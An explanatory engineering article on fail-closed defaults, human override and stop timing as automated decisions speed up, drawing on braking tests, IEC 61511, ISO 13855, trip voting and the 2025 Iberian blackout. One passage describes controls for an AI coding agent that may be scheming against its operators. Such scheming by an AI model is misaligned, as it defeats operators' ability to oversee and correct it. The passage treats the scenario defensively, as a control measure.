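# Keeping Fail-Closed Defaults and Human Override Working as Automated Decisions Speed Up

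## What fail-closed and human override mean, and what acceleration changes

Engineers give many automated systems two protections: the system stops by itself when part of it fails, and a person can step in. Both take time, so both can work at one speed and fail at a higher one. Automatic emergency braking, for example, uses cameras and other sensors to watch the road and applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent. *Out with the Old (Automatic Emergency Braking), In with the New* (2024), from the American motoring club AAA, reports tests in which cars from 2017 and 2018 avoided 51% of forward collisions at speeds up to 35 mph. According to Kelley Blue Book, a car-pricing publisher, they avoided 73% at 12 mph, 47% at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. The brakes were the same at each speed, but at 35 mph a car covers the same gap in about a third of the time it takes at 12 mph, and it needs more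 road to stop. The 2024 models avoided every collision at all three speeds, so better design can raise the speed at which braking works. There is still a limit, since one of the four cars that went on to a test at 45 mph failed to avoid the collision.

Chemical plants, trading firms, software services and air defence crews also rely on stops and overrides, and their decisions can speed up while those safeguards stay the same.

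### The basic terms

A system is fail-closed if, when a check, component or signal fails, it withholds the action or goes to a safe state. It is fail-open if the action proceeds without the failed part. Hypereum Tech, a software vendor, gives the example of an AI service that sends each request to a policy engine, which decides whether the service may produce a given output. If the engine does not answer within 200 milliseconds, a fail-closed service returns an error, and a fail-open one continues without the check. The vendor reports that most AI systems it has looked at continue, though it gives no count and sells a product that halts instead. Because the timeout treats a late answer as a missing one, a fail-open service skips the check even when the engine is working but slow.

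The safe state is the condition that designers intend a system to reach when it can no longer be trusted to operate. For a press or a saw, that is usually standstill. A trip is an automatic move to the safe state, triggered by a measured condition such as a pressure above its limit. *Fail‑Safe Motor Circuits*, a guide for electrical designers, distinguishes the safe state from "off", although people often assume they are the same. A circuit's wiring determines its resting state, but the safe state depends on what the motor drives and whom it could hurt.

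An override is a person's ability to stop, reverse or replace an automated decision in time to change the outcome. A button that takes effect only after the harm is not an override, however reliable it is. A kill switch is a single command that halts a system's activity. In trading, it cancels orders that have not yet executed but leaves completed trades in place, so it limits a loss without undoing it.

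With a human in the loop, no action takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The two differ most when the person is absent or too slow. An in-the-loop system then blocks the action, so it is fail-closed towards the human, while an on-the-loop system lets the action through and is fail-open towards the human, even if the rest of the system fails closed. A design that asks for approval but goes ahead after ten seconds without a reply is therefore an on-the-loop system.

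### Why "open" and "closed" confuse people

"Open" and "closed" have opposite effects in valves and electrical circuits, since a closed valve stops the flow and a closed circuit lets the current run. Either usage can seem to apply to network equipment. NetScaler's *Ethernet Bypass and Link-Down Propagation* describes one family of appliances in which a relay closes when power fails and joins the input port to the output port, so traffic passes as if the appliance were not there.

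Most vendors use "fail-open" to describe equipment that lets traffic through when it fails. Palo Alto Networks' *Fail Open* uses the term this way and adds that the traffic then flows without any of the firewall's policies or filters; the company leaves the feature off by default. Technology Evangelist's *Trick or Treating and Why Failing Open is Failing Safe* (2012) uses the term in the opposite sense, based on an electrical circuit, which carries no current when open. It calls letting traffic through "fails-closed" and urges that security equipment should always "fail-open", meaning that it should block everything. A customer who followed that advice and bought a firewall that fails open in Palo Alto Networks' sense would get one that lets traffic through when it fails instead of blocking it.

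"Fail-safe" is not a clear substitute for "fail-closed", because sources use it for opposite behaviors. Garland Technology's *Bypass vs Failsafe* applies the word to network devices that keep the link running when they break. In an Intel manual, ManualsOnline's *Fail-through Switch (Security Level)*, the "fail-safe" setting blocks the traffic. Slade's *Dictionary of Information Security* (2006) notes that security people sometimes take the term to mean a tendency to fail open.

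The confusion reflects a real disagreement about what needs protecting. iDigHardware, a website on door fittings, explains that a fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, while a fail-secure lock stays locked on the side from which people enter. An unlocked door is good for people in a fire but bad for the property behind it, although the hardware on most escape routes lets people out either way. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *fail safe* as a shutdown that prevents damage but might still compromise security, and *fail secure* as one that preserves security but might still cause damage.

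Process engineers name a valve by its position. The functional-safety firm exida defines a fail-open valve as one that moves to the open position when its energy source fails. All About Circuits, an electronics teaching site, recommends fail-open valves for cooling water, because running without coolant usually does severe damage. Such a valve is fail-closed in its effect, because it takes the plant to its safe state. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2020), a bulletin for the chemical industry, notes that "fail-open" describes only what happens when air or power is lost. A broken linkage or a rusty stem can still hold the valve shut.

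The way to cut through all this is to ignore the position of the part and ask what happens to the hazardous action.

| Device | What happens on failure | Everyday label | By its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel valve with a closing spring | Valve shuts, fuel stops | Fail-closed | Fail-closed |
| Cooling-water valve with an opening spring | Valve opens, water flows | Fail-open | Fail-closed |
| Firewall with a bypass relay | Relay closes, traffic passes unchecked | Fail-open; "fails-closed" to some | Fail-open |
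| Software circuit breaker (cuts off calls to a failing component) | Breaker opens, calls stop | "Open" | Fail-closed if the action needs the call; fail-open if the program goes on without it |

### From brakes to access rules

The idea began with machinery. On a train, air pressure holds the brakes off. If a pipe splits or a carriage comes uncoupled, the pressure falls and the brakes go on. In a lift, cable tension holds the brakes off, and if the cable breaks, they grip the rails in the shaft. The dead man's switch extends this to the operator. Someone driving an airport baggage cart or pushing a lawnmower has to keep holding a handle, and the machine stops when they let go. Each machine needs a steady input to keep running and stops when it loses that input. Exida calls the electrical version "de-energize to trip".

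In these old stops, the fault itself applies the brake. No separate component has to detect the fault, interpret it and send a command, each of which takes time. Many newer stops have lost this advantage. The old stops, however, respond only to the loss of whatever holds them off. A dead man's switch detects when an operator lets go of the handle, but not when the operator grips it while looking elsewhere.

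Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, brought the principle to computing under the name "fail-safe defaults". They credit it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. The rule is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so a program gets no access unless some condition grants it. They argue that an error in a mechanism that grants permission usually causes a wrong refusal, which somebody complains about, whereas an error in a mechanism that lists what to forbid tends to let something through, which nobody may notice in normal use. Unlike the example of the burst brake pipe, this argument also covers cases that the designer failed to think of, but it leads to the same conclusion that a system should do nothing when in doubt.

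The rule has since become part of formal requirements. STIG Viewer's *Firewall Security Requirements Guide* (2018), a copy of US Defense Department rules, requires a firewall to block all traffic when its filtering fails. Anyone who wants it to fail open must get formal acceptance of the risk. The guide recommends a second filtering device to take over the traffic, so that blocking need not cause an outage.

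That recommendation matters because wrong refusals disrupt work. Saltzer and Schroeder counted it as an advantage that such refusals are easy to notice, but this is also why people switch the protection off. Hypereum Tech admits that its fail-closed design was unpopular inside the company at first, since every unreliable connection and every slow start of the policy engine halted the product. A faster system halts more times in a day, which strengthens the case for letting requests through "just until it recovers".

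### Four kinds of acceleration

"Faster" can mean less time per decision, more decisions per second, more systems deciding at once, or faster changes to the system itself. These often occur together, but they damage different parts of a safeguard, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Acceleration can leave less time for each decision, but it doesn't shorten the minimum time a sensor needs to register a fault, a valve needs to travel, or a person needs to look, understand and act. Aircraft and engine controls can require a correct input every 10 to 100 milliseconds, which is too short for a person to approve each one. A person may still set limits beforehand or switch the whole function off, but can no longer control individual decisions.

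A higher rate of decisions can defeat a check even if the time allowed for each decision stays the same. Suppose a clerk needs a minute to review a refund, and software that used to propose sixty an hour now proposes six hundred. Either the queue keeps growing, the clerk spends six seconds on each case, or nine in ten go through unread. Software checks can be overloaded too. Cisco's *Snort Fail Open vs. Hardware Bypass* describes a firewall option that lets traffic pass without inspection when the inspection program, Snort, is "busy or down". Load alone can therefore remove the check without the program failing in the ordinary sense. If the owner has chosen to drop the traffic instead, load can cut off the service. A higher rate also means that more faulty actions get through before any given stop takes effect.

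When more systems make decisions at once, stops that each cover one system can miss problems that arise between systems. A kill switch halts only its own system, and the person beside it usually watches only that system. Two programs that react to each other can drive one another to extremes while each stays within its own limits. Fail-closed defaults can also turn a small fault into a general outage, as when a hundred services depend on one policy engine and all halt when it does. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimize the mechanism that all users share. They were concerned about information leaks and the difficulty of satisfying every user that the mechanism was sound, but the advice applies here too.

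The faster a system changes, the sooner tests of its stop mechanism go out of date, even if nobody changes the mechanism itself, because a test covers only the version that engineers tested. Suppose the policy engine took 50 milliseconds when somebody chose a 200-millisecond timeout, and a year of added rules has brought it to 250. In a fail-open service, the check now always times out and never applies. Saltzer and Schroeder asked designers to be sceptical of proposals to gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed since. A passed safety test is a similar kind of remembered result. Hypereum Tech tries to keep up by running automated tests on its code that simulate a component failure and confirm that the system returns an error. These tests should catch a new path around the check, but not necessarily a check that has become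 too slow under real traffic.

Fixing one problem can also make another worse. Storing the results of earlier checks speeds up each decision but makes the system more likely to act on a permission that someone has since withdrawn. Adding more checkers helps with volume, but more components then have to agree, and someone has to be able to stop them all together.

### Systems with no safe state

For some systems, stopping can itself cause harm. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down and wait for an engineer. A power grid that disconnects its customers to protect its equipment also cuts power to hospitals. A ship that withholds fire because one of its checks has failed avoids a mistaken shot but may be hit by the missile it was tracking. In cases like these, the designer still has to choose between the consequences of acting and those of stopping, even if one of them is called the default.

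Sometimes continuing is a safer default than stopping. A pilot landing on an aircraft carrier opens the throttle to full power at touchdown, before knowing whether the arresting wires have caught the aircraft. If they have missed, the aircraft is fast enough to take off again, whereas with its engines cut it would go into the sea.

When stopping a system would be unsafe, engineers try to keep its function running despite the fault. They may fit three computers that do the same calculation and let the two that agree outvote the third. After another fault, the remaining two may disagree, so redundancy can delay the loss of the function but does not settle what to do when the backups run out. Engineers may instead accept a reduced service that loses some functions but keeps the essential ones running. Under both approaches, overriding the system is harder than halting it, because the person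 has to replace the automated decision with a better one. That requires knowing the state of the system well enough to take it over, which takes longer than pressing a button.

Whether a safe state exists can also depend on speed. A hospital that returns to paper when its ordering software halts has a safe state only while staff can write orders about as fast as the software handled them. If the volume grows to ten times what they can manage by hand, patients will go without their medicines even though the halt worked as designed.

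## How much time a stop has

A stop prevents harm only if it finishes before the harm happens:

detection + decision + command + settling < deadline

The terms on the left add up to the stop time. Detection lasts from the onset of the fault until something registers it. Decision lasts until a person or program chooses to stop, command lasts until the order arrives, and settling lasts until the fault has no further effects. The deadline is the time from the onset of the fault to harm if nothing intervenes. Both the stop time and the deadline start at the fault, not the alarm, so a slow sensor uses up some of the available time before anyone knows there is a problem.

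### Which parts get shorter

Faster computers shorten some kinds of detection. Many electronic systems test themselves for faults at intervals, and a fault that appears just after one test goes unnoticed until the next. *The Importance of Time*, from the chipmaker Analog Devices, therefore counts the whole test interval, plus the time to act, against the deadline. A faster processor can run the test more often, but it can't make a temperature sensor in a chemical plant respond sooner. The sensor usually sits in a thermowell, a metal sleeve that has to warm up before the sensor does. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine PTQ, gives thermowells a typical response time of 5 to 40 seconds.

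When the only sign of a fault is a missing message, detection takes as long as the designer has set the program to wait. *Maxwait* (2026) describes an emergency braking program that combines readings from lidar (a laser sensor) and radar. In a simple version, the fault handler runs only when a late lidar message arrives, so it never runs if the message never comes. Adding a timer lets the program detect the missing message after a fixed maximum wait. A faster processor does not shorten that wait. The designer can shorten it only if messages arrive more punctually, because otherwise the program would treat healthy but late messages as faults.

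A safety controller typically responds in 100 to 300 milliseconds, according to Ed Marszal, president of the process-safety consultancy Kenexis. A person takes seconds or minutes, partly because they have to work out what is wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a stop need not wait for a full explanation, since an automatic limit can act on a warning sign first. In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) argues that human intervention in each decision often defeats the purpose of using AI, which is partly its speed. He proposes that people instead adjust the limits at their own pace. A stop then doesn't have to wait for a person's decision, but only if the limits cover the fault.

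A stop command travels almost instantly over a wire but more slowly through layers of software, where queues can delay it further. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) reports that one step in an automated response to cyberattacks on cars took up to 1,710 milliseconds. In that step, a management program starts software on the system's computers. A car at 100 km/h travels nearly 50 metres in 1,710 milliseconds.

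Settling is often the longest part of an automatic stop, and computers have the least effect on it. By Marszal's rule of thumb, a valve closes at about an inch per second, so a six-inch valve takes six seconds. If the sensor and the controller take 0.3 seconds each, the whole stop takes 6.6 seconds, and a controller ten times as fast would save 0.27 seconds. Settling can also take longer as a machine speeds up. With the same braking force, a machine moving twice as fast takes twice as long to stop and travels four times as far.

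An automated system can keep acting after a stop if it has actions already queued. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models that control robots, describes models that plan a whole sequence of movements from a single observation, which makes the motion smoother. If a stop blocks only new plans, the robot still carries out the rest of the current one. If fifty movements remain, a faster robot finishes them sooner but still makes all fifty unless the stop also clears the queue. The survey adds that safety checks take time too, and in situations that last milliseconds, the delay can make a correct decision useless.

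All of these figures should be worst cases, because an average would hide the times when the stop comes too late. The OPC Foundation's *3.1.1.10 safety function response time*, written for industrial networks, defines response time as the longest time from a sensor's activation to the safe state, even with errors or failures in the safety function itself.

### Counting what gets through

For a system that takes many small actions, it is often more useful to count the faulty ones than to look for a single moment of harm. Exposure is the number of faulty actions that the system completes before the stop takes effect:

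exposure = action rate × stop time

Suppose refund software begins to issue wrong refunds. A monitor takes 5 seconds to detect the fault, a person takes 20 seconds to decide, the stop command takes 1 second, and the remaining activity takes 4 seconds to settle. The stop time is 30 seconds. In that time, the firm issues 300 wrong refunds if the software runs at 10 a second, and 30,000 if it runs at 1,000 a second.

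| Stop | Stop time | Exposure at 10 actions a second | Exposure at 1,000 actions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides | 30 s | 300 | 30,000 |
| Same equipment, no wait for a person | 10 s | 100 | 10,000 |
| Fast automatic trip | 0.1 s | 1 | 100 |

To keep exposure at 300 after the increase, the firm would need a stop time of 0.3 seconds, which is too short for a person to make a decision. Removing the person would not be enough, because detection, command and settling would still take 10 seconds, during which 10,000 refunds would go through. The fast trip works because all its parts together take no more than a tenth of a second.

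The calculation assumes that every action after the fault is wrong. If only one refund in a hundred is wrong, the same stop time gives a hundredth of the exposure, but the monitor will probably take longer to detect the fault. When actions differ greatly in size, their total value matters more than their count.

When exposure sets the deadline, faster actions shorten it. If the firm can absorb 300 wrong refunds, its deadline is 300 divided by the action rate, which gives 30 seconds at the old rate of 10 refunds per second and 0.3 seconds at the new rate of 1,000. For a reactor, the deadline depends instead on how fast the temperature rises, and for a moving car, on how fast the gap closes.

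A stop in the refund software, like a kill switch in trading, does not undo completed actions. The alternative is to hold each action until it has passed a check. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies this to an AI agent that writes code and may be scheming, meaning secretly working against its operators. The agent's code cannot reach anything important until it passes review, so it matters less if a person is slow to shut the agent down. Some problems will still be found only after the code has gone in. The operators then have to trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean baseline, remove it from every build and check it again, which is more work when the agent writes faster.

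### Process safety time in chemical plants

Engineering standards already contain the inequality, under a different name in each industry. In IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, the deadline is the process safety time. It runs from a failure in the process or its ordinary controls to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The safety function is a sensor, a controller and a device such as a valve, which together bring the plant to its safe state. The standard requires engineers to specify response times short enough to reach that state within the process safety time.

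Marszal, who sits on the committee responsible for the standard, thinks this starts the clock too early. In his example, a reactor's cooling pump fails and the process safety time starts at once. But some coolant keeps flowing, and the reactor then has to heat up through its normal range to the trip point, and the thermowell has to warm up as well. Several minutes may pass before the safety function has anything to respond to. In January 2025 he said that the committee planned to base the requirement instead on a "maximum equipment response time", which starts when the sensor's surroundings are hot enough to cause a trip. *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025) similarly divides the process safety time into the time to reach the trip point and the time then left to respond.

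A common rule of thumb is that a safety function should respond within half the process safety time, but the resulting limit depends on when that time starts. Suppose the reactor takes five minutes to reach its trip point and bursts one minute later. Counting all six minutes gives a limit of three minutes, and a function that took that long after the trip point would finish two minutes after the explosion. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) avoids this by counting from the trip point, which makes the limit 30 seconds.

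Even then, Dearden finds the figure of one half somewhat arbitrary, and Marszal says it is unnecessary as long as the whole function responds in time. Dearden argues for some margin because stops slow down with age, as valves stick and deposits build up on sensors. His condition is that the sensor, controller and valve times expected at the end of the equipment's planned service must add up to less than the process safety time minus an allowance for inaccuracy in the trip setting. If a stop initially takes half that limit, its response time can double before it breaks the condition. Doubling over ten years means slowing by 10% of the original time each year, or about 7% a year compounded. Dearden suggests allowing 0.5% a year for equipment that is not expected to slow, such as most electrical switching, so the rule of half is far stricter than such equipment needs.

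Stopping as early as possible also has drawbacks. Gould describes a refinery steam system in which an immediate trip might shut down equipment that the ordinary controls could have brought back to normal, and a loss of steam could set off further shutdowns. Engineers simulated how quickly the temperature would rise and chose a trip with two set points, the lower of which acts only after a delay. The delay was acceptable because the simulation showed that the pipework would still be safe.

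### The fault tolerant time interval in cars

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls the deadline the fault tolerant time interval. It is the shortest time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) states the car industry's version of the inequality, that the fault detection time plus the fault reaction time must be less than this interval. The reaction time runs from the decision to the safe state. If many components share a function, each can add delay. Moving the work to one central computer reduces the delay but creates a single point of failure, so the designer has to add redundancy.

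The deadline is hard to measure. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), the standard asks engineers to identify the interval and divide it up but gives very little guidance on how. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) add in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* that engineers can record exactly when a fault begins but rely on subjective judgement for when the hazardous event begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Testers then introduce a fault and measure how long the score takes to pass a threshold. This makes the measurement repeatable, but people still have to choose the threshold, and a higher one lengthens the measured interval without giving the stop any more real time.

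A driverless car in traffic cannot always reach safety by switching off. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) examines a design that passes control to a backup system and then slows the car. The entire switch-over, including the time the arbitration logic takes to choose the right system, has to fit within the available interval.

*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) applies the same intervals to networked IT systems. An automated reaction has to succeed before the fault tolerant time interval ends, and people handle the faults that have no automated reaction. They get no extra time, so this works only where those faults develop slowly.

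### Machine guards and ISO 13855

ISO 13855 expresses the time limit for a stop as a distance. For example, a press may sit behind a light curtain, a row of beams across the opening that stops the press when a hand breaks one of them. The beams must be far enough from the press that it stops before the hand reaches it. The older formula was S = K × T + C, where S is the distance from the beams to the danger, K is the speed of the approaching body, T is the stop time and C is an extra allowance. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines T as the time from when the sensor is activated until the machine has achieved the intended risk reduction.

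Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

DDS takes the place of C and allows for how far a hand can reach past the beams before they react. Z covers factors specific to the installation, such as measurement errors and weakening brakes. K is 2,000 mm per second for a hand or arm and 1,600 for a walking person. If using 2,000 gives a distance above 500 mm, the designer may use 1,600 instead, as long as the new distance is at least 500 mm.

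Suppose the control system takes 0.04 seconds, the press takes 0.25 seconds to stop and the tolerance is 0.01 seconds, so T is 0.3 seconds. Let DDS be 80 mm and Z 20 mm. The hand speed gives 2,000 × 0.3 + 100 = 700 mm. Since this is above 500 mm, the designer may use the lower speed, which gives 1,600 × 0.3 + 100 = 580 mm.

Now the factory runs the press at twice the speed with the same brake, so stopping takes 0.5 seconds. T rises to 0.55 seconds, which increases the required distance to 980 mm. The light curtain still detects every hand, but at 580 mm it is 400 mm too close. Doubling the speed of the control system would reduce the required distance by only 32 mm.

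The designer can keep the slow brake by moving the curtain further away, which gives the press more time to stop. Holding a payment for an hour before releasing it likewise gives a software stop more time to act. But the extra time depends on the assumed speed of approach, and ISO 13855 does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine. For mobile machines, the 2024 edition adds the distance the machine travels while stopping, so a faster vehicle needs more space even if it takes the same time to stop.

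### When more speed helps

Faster detection and a faster trip improve safety whenever the deadline stays the same. A better controller does not make a reactor with a failed cooling pump heat up any sooner, so every second saved in the stop adds to the margin.

If the system that produces the faulty actions speeds up too, the stop time has to fall by at least the same factor as the action rate rises. Suppose that the rate rises from r to k × r. Let *a* be the part of the original stop time that speeds up by the same factor, and *f* the part that stays fixed:

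exposure = k × r × (f + a/k) = r × (k × f + a)

The part of a stop that speeds up with the software lets through the same number of faulty actions as before, but exposure from the fixed part grows in proportion to k. In the refund example, detection and command take 6 seconds and could become a hundred times faster. Waiting for a person and settling take the other 24 seconds, which would stay the same. At 1,000 refunds a second, exposure would then be 24,060 refunds, compared with 30,000 if no part of the stop had sped up. To bring it back to 300, the firm would have to cut the fixed part to 0.24 seconds by removing the wait for a person and cancelling refunds already in the queue.

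A monitor that trips after fifty bad results will trip sooner at a higher action rate without any redesign, but one that checks the accounts every five seconds will not get faster. The 0.1-second trip more than meets the condition because the action rate rises a hundredfold while the stop time falls three-hundredfold, so exposure drops from 300 to 100.

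## Automatic trips in industrial plants, machines and power grids

A trip that is fast enough to meet its deadline can still fail to prevent harm, because it may be broken when needed or because stopping may create a new danger. Acceleration can make both problems worse. The more often a plant needs its trip, the more likely the trip is to be broken on one of those occasions. In a network of connected machines, one trip can set off others within a second.

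### Inside a safety instrumented system

Process plants usually have two automatic systems. The ordinary controller adjusts valves and pumps all day to keep production steady. The safety instrumented system does nothing until a measurement passes a limit, and then it shuts down the dangerous part of the process. Suppose that gas flows into a vessel that could burst:

1. A pressure sensor sends its reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. A cut wire carries no current, so the system cannot mistake it for low pressure, which would still give 4 milliamps.
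2. A logic solver, which is a computer for safety functions, compares the reading with the trip limit.
3. While the pressure is normal, the logic solver powers a solenoid valve, a small electric valve that feeds compressed air to the main gas valve. When the pressure passes the limit, the logic solver switches this power off.
4. The solenoid valve releases the air, and a spring pushes the main gas valve shut.

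A "de-energise to trip" system shuts the gas valve if the power fails, an output cable breaks or an air line bursts. It works on the same principle as a train's air brakes. But a brief dip in the power supply can also shut down a healthy plant.

Some functions need power to trip, rather than tripping when power is lost. A system that floods a room with carbon dioxide to put out a fire could suffocate people if it went off in a power cut. Many circuit breakers on power grids need current from a battery to open. In such systems, a flat battery or a broken wire disables the trip without any visible effect, so engineers have to monitor the battery and the wiring.

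De-energising does not help if a sensor freezes at a normal reading or the gas valve sticks open, and these faults may go unnoticed until a test or an emergency.

The safety system also has to be independent of the ordinary controller, because a fault in the controller often creates the danger. Suppose the pressure rises because the controller's valve has jammed open. If the safety system relied on the same valve, it could not stop the gas. If the two systems shared a pressure sensor that read too low, the controller would let in more gas and the safety system would not trip. Plants therefore usually give the safety system its own sensors, logic solver and valves.

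### Watchdogs and voting

A logic solver can freeze with its output on, which would leave the gas valve open. A watchdog timer, a separate circuit that counts down, guards against this. The program has to restart the count each time it completes a cycle. If the count reaches zero, the watchdog cuts the output and the valve closes. The watchdog doesn't detect a program that keeps running but calculates the wrong answer.

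The watchdog's limit has to suit the program's cycle time. Suppose a cycle takes 40 milliseconds and the watchdog allows 100. If engineers add calculations that lengthen the cycle to 110 milliseconds, the watchdog will trip a healthy plant. They can raise the limit to 200 milliseconds, but a real freeze may then go unnoticed for twice as long.

Sensors can fail by missing a real danger or by causing a false trip. Adding sensors reduces one or both of these risks, depending on how many have to agree. In a 1oo2 ("one out of two") arrangement, either of two sensors can trip the plant. In 2oo2, both have to agree, and in 2oo3, any two of three. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and, at any given check of a healthy process, a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the sensors fail independently, the chances are as follows:

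| Arrangement | Missed danger | False trip |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| 1oo2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 2oo2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 2oo3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A 1oo2 system, which trips when either of two sensors detects danger, misses the fewest dangers but has nearly twice as many false trips as a single sensor. False trips are a safety problem as well as an expense, because restarting a plant has its own hazards and staff may bypass a trip that keeps stopping production for no reason. A 2oo3 system, which trips when at least two of three sensors detect danger, has fewer missed dangers and fewer false trips than a single sensor, but it requires a third sensor.

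In practice, sensors do not fail independently, because the same dirt can block all three or the same technician can set them all wrongly. If 5% of missed dangers come from causes that affect every sensor, the chance of a miss rises to about 0.06% for 1oo2 and 0.08% for 2oo3. Most of that chance comes from the shared causes, so adding another identical sensor would hardly help, but using a different type of sensor might.

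### When cutting the power is dangerous

A machine may become more dangerous if it loses power. An electromagnet that is lifting scrap steel drops its load, and a heavy grinding wheel may spin for minutes if its motor was also its brake. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore distinguishes three ways to stop:

- **Category 0** removes power from the moving parts at once.
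- **Category 1** uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then removes it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on, for example to hold a robot arm in position.

An emergency stop has to be Category 0 or 1. Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, so it suits a machine that stops quickly without power. Category 1, a controlled stop, suits a grinding wheel, but it depends on the motor and its electronics still working. Designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay in case the controlled stop fails.

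That timer can become a hazard if the machine runs faster. Suppose the motor can stop a wheel turning at 3,000 revolutions per minute in 4 seconds, and the timer cuts the power after 5. If the factory later runs the wheel at 4,500 revolutions per minute, the same braking force needs 6 seconds to stop it. The timer still cuts the power after 5 seconds, when the wheel is turning at 750 revolutions per minute, and the wheel then coasts without a brake.

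### What happens when demands become more frequent

A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act. In many process plants, years pass between demands, so a trip can break without anyone noticing until the next test. Let λ be the rate of these hidden failures and τ the time between tests. On average, a failure occurs halfway between two tests and leaves the trip out of action for τ/2. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore

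PFDavg ≈ λτ/2

The hazard rate is the number of times a year that a demand arrives while the trip is broken:

hazard rate ≈ demand rate × PFDavg

Suppose the trip breaks 0.02 times a year, or once in fifty years, and staff test it every year. Its average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) is then 0.01. If the plant needs the trip 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, the hazard rate is 0.001 a year, or one accident in a thousand years.

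With 10 demands a year, the same formula gives a hazard rate of 0.1. This can't be right, because the trip breaks only 0.02 times a year. The first demand after each breakdown causes an accident, which reveals the fault, so there cannot be more accidents than breakdowns. If demands arrive at random at a rate D, a more accurate formula is

hazard rate ≈ λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ)) / (Dτ)]

| Demands a year | Simple formula | More accurate formula |
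|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00097 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0074 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0198 |

Going from 0.1 to 10 demands a year raises the hazard rate almost twentyfold, to about one accident in 55 years, even though the trip is just as reliable. Increasing demands beyond 10 a year makes little difference, because nearly every breakdown of the trip already leads to an accident.

More frequent demands also make yearly tests less useful. With 0.1 demands a year, testing every six months instead of every twelve halves the hazard rate. With 10 demands a year, the same change only reduces the rate from 0.018 to 0.016, because a demand usually exposes the fault before a test does. The plant then needs equipment that breaks less often, or self-tests that run much more often than demands arrive.

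IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, rates safety functions differently depending on how often they are needed. In low-demand mode, where a function is needed no more than once a year, it uses the average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFDavg). It uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour in high-demand mode, where the function is needed more often, and in continuous mode, where the function keeps the machine safe as part of normal operation.

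When a part has no backup in high-demand mode, the standard also lets designers take credit for a self-test only if it detects the fault and brings the machine to its safe state within the process safety time, or runs at least 100 times as often as demands arrive. At a ratio of exactly 100, a fault lasts on average for half a test interval, so the chance of a demand in that time is about 0.5%. If demands become ten times as frequent and the self-test does not, the chance rises to about 5%. If workers reach through a press's light curtain four times an hour, for example, a self-test every nine seconds meets the ratio. At forty times an hour, the self-test has to run every 0.9 seconds.

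The ratio of 100 comes from the second edition of the standard, published in 2010. According to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the third edition should appear in early 2027. IEC, which publishes the standard, says the draft of Part 2 has new requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures, so designers who rely on the ratio should check it against the new text.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

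The hazard-rate formula treats each trip separately, but on a power grid, one trip can create a demand on the next. This happened across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, and about 55 million people lost power. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published a factual report that October and a final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), this was the first blackout in continental Europe to involve a cascade of generator disconnections along with rising voltage.

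*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains the cascade through reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the local voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so when one disconnected, the absorption stopped and the voltage rose. The disconnection also reduced the current in the power lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage further. The higher voltage then triggered protective disconnections at other plants, which raised it again.

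In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators damped the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but this also raised the voltage, which was still within the permitted range at 12:32. The times below come from Bialek and from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of press slides.

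| Time | Seconds after 12:32:00 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | 0–57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units drop another 208 MW. The voltage rises. |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 77–78 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces. |
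| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding begins. |
| 12:33:20 | 80 | The link to Morocco trips. |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | The alternating-current lines to France trip. |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The direct-current link to France stops exporting, and the peninsula is cut off. |

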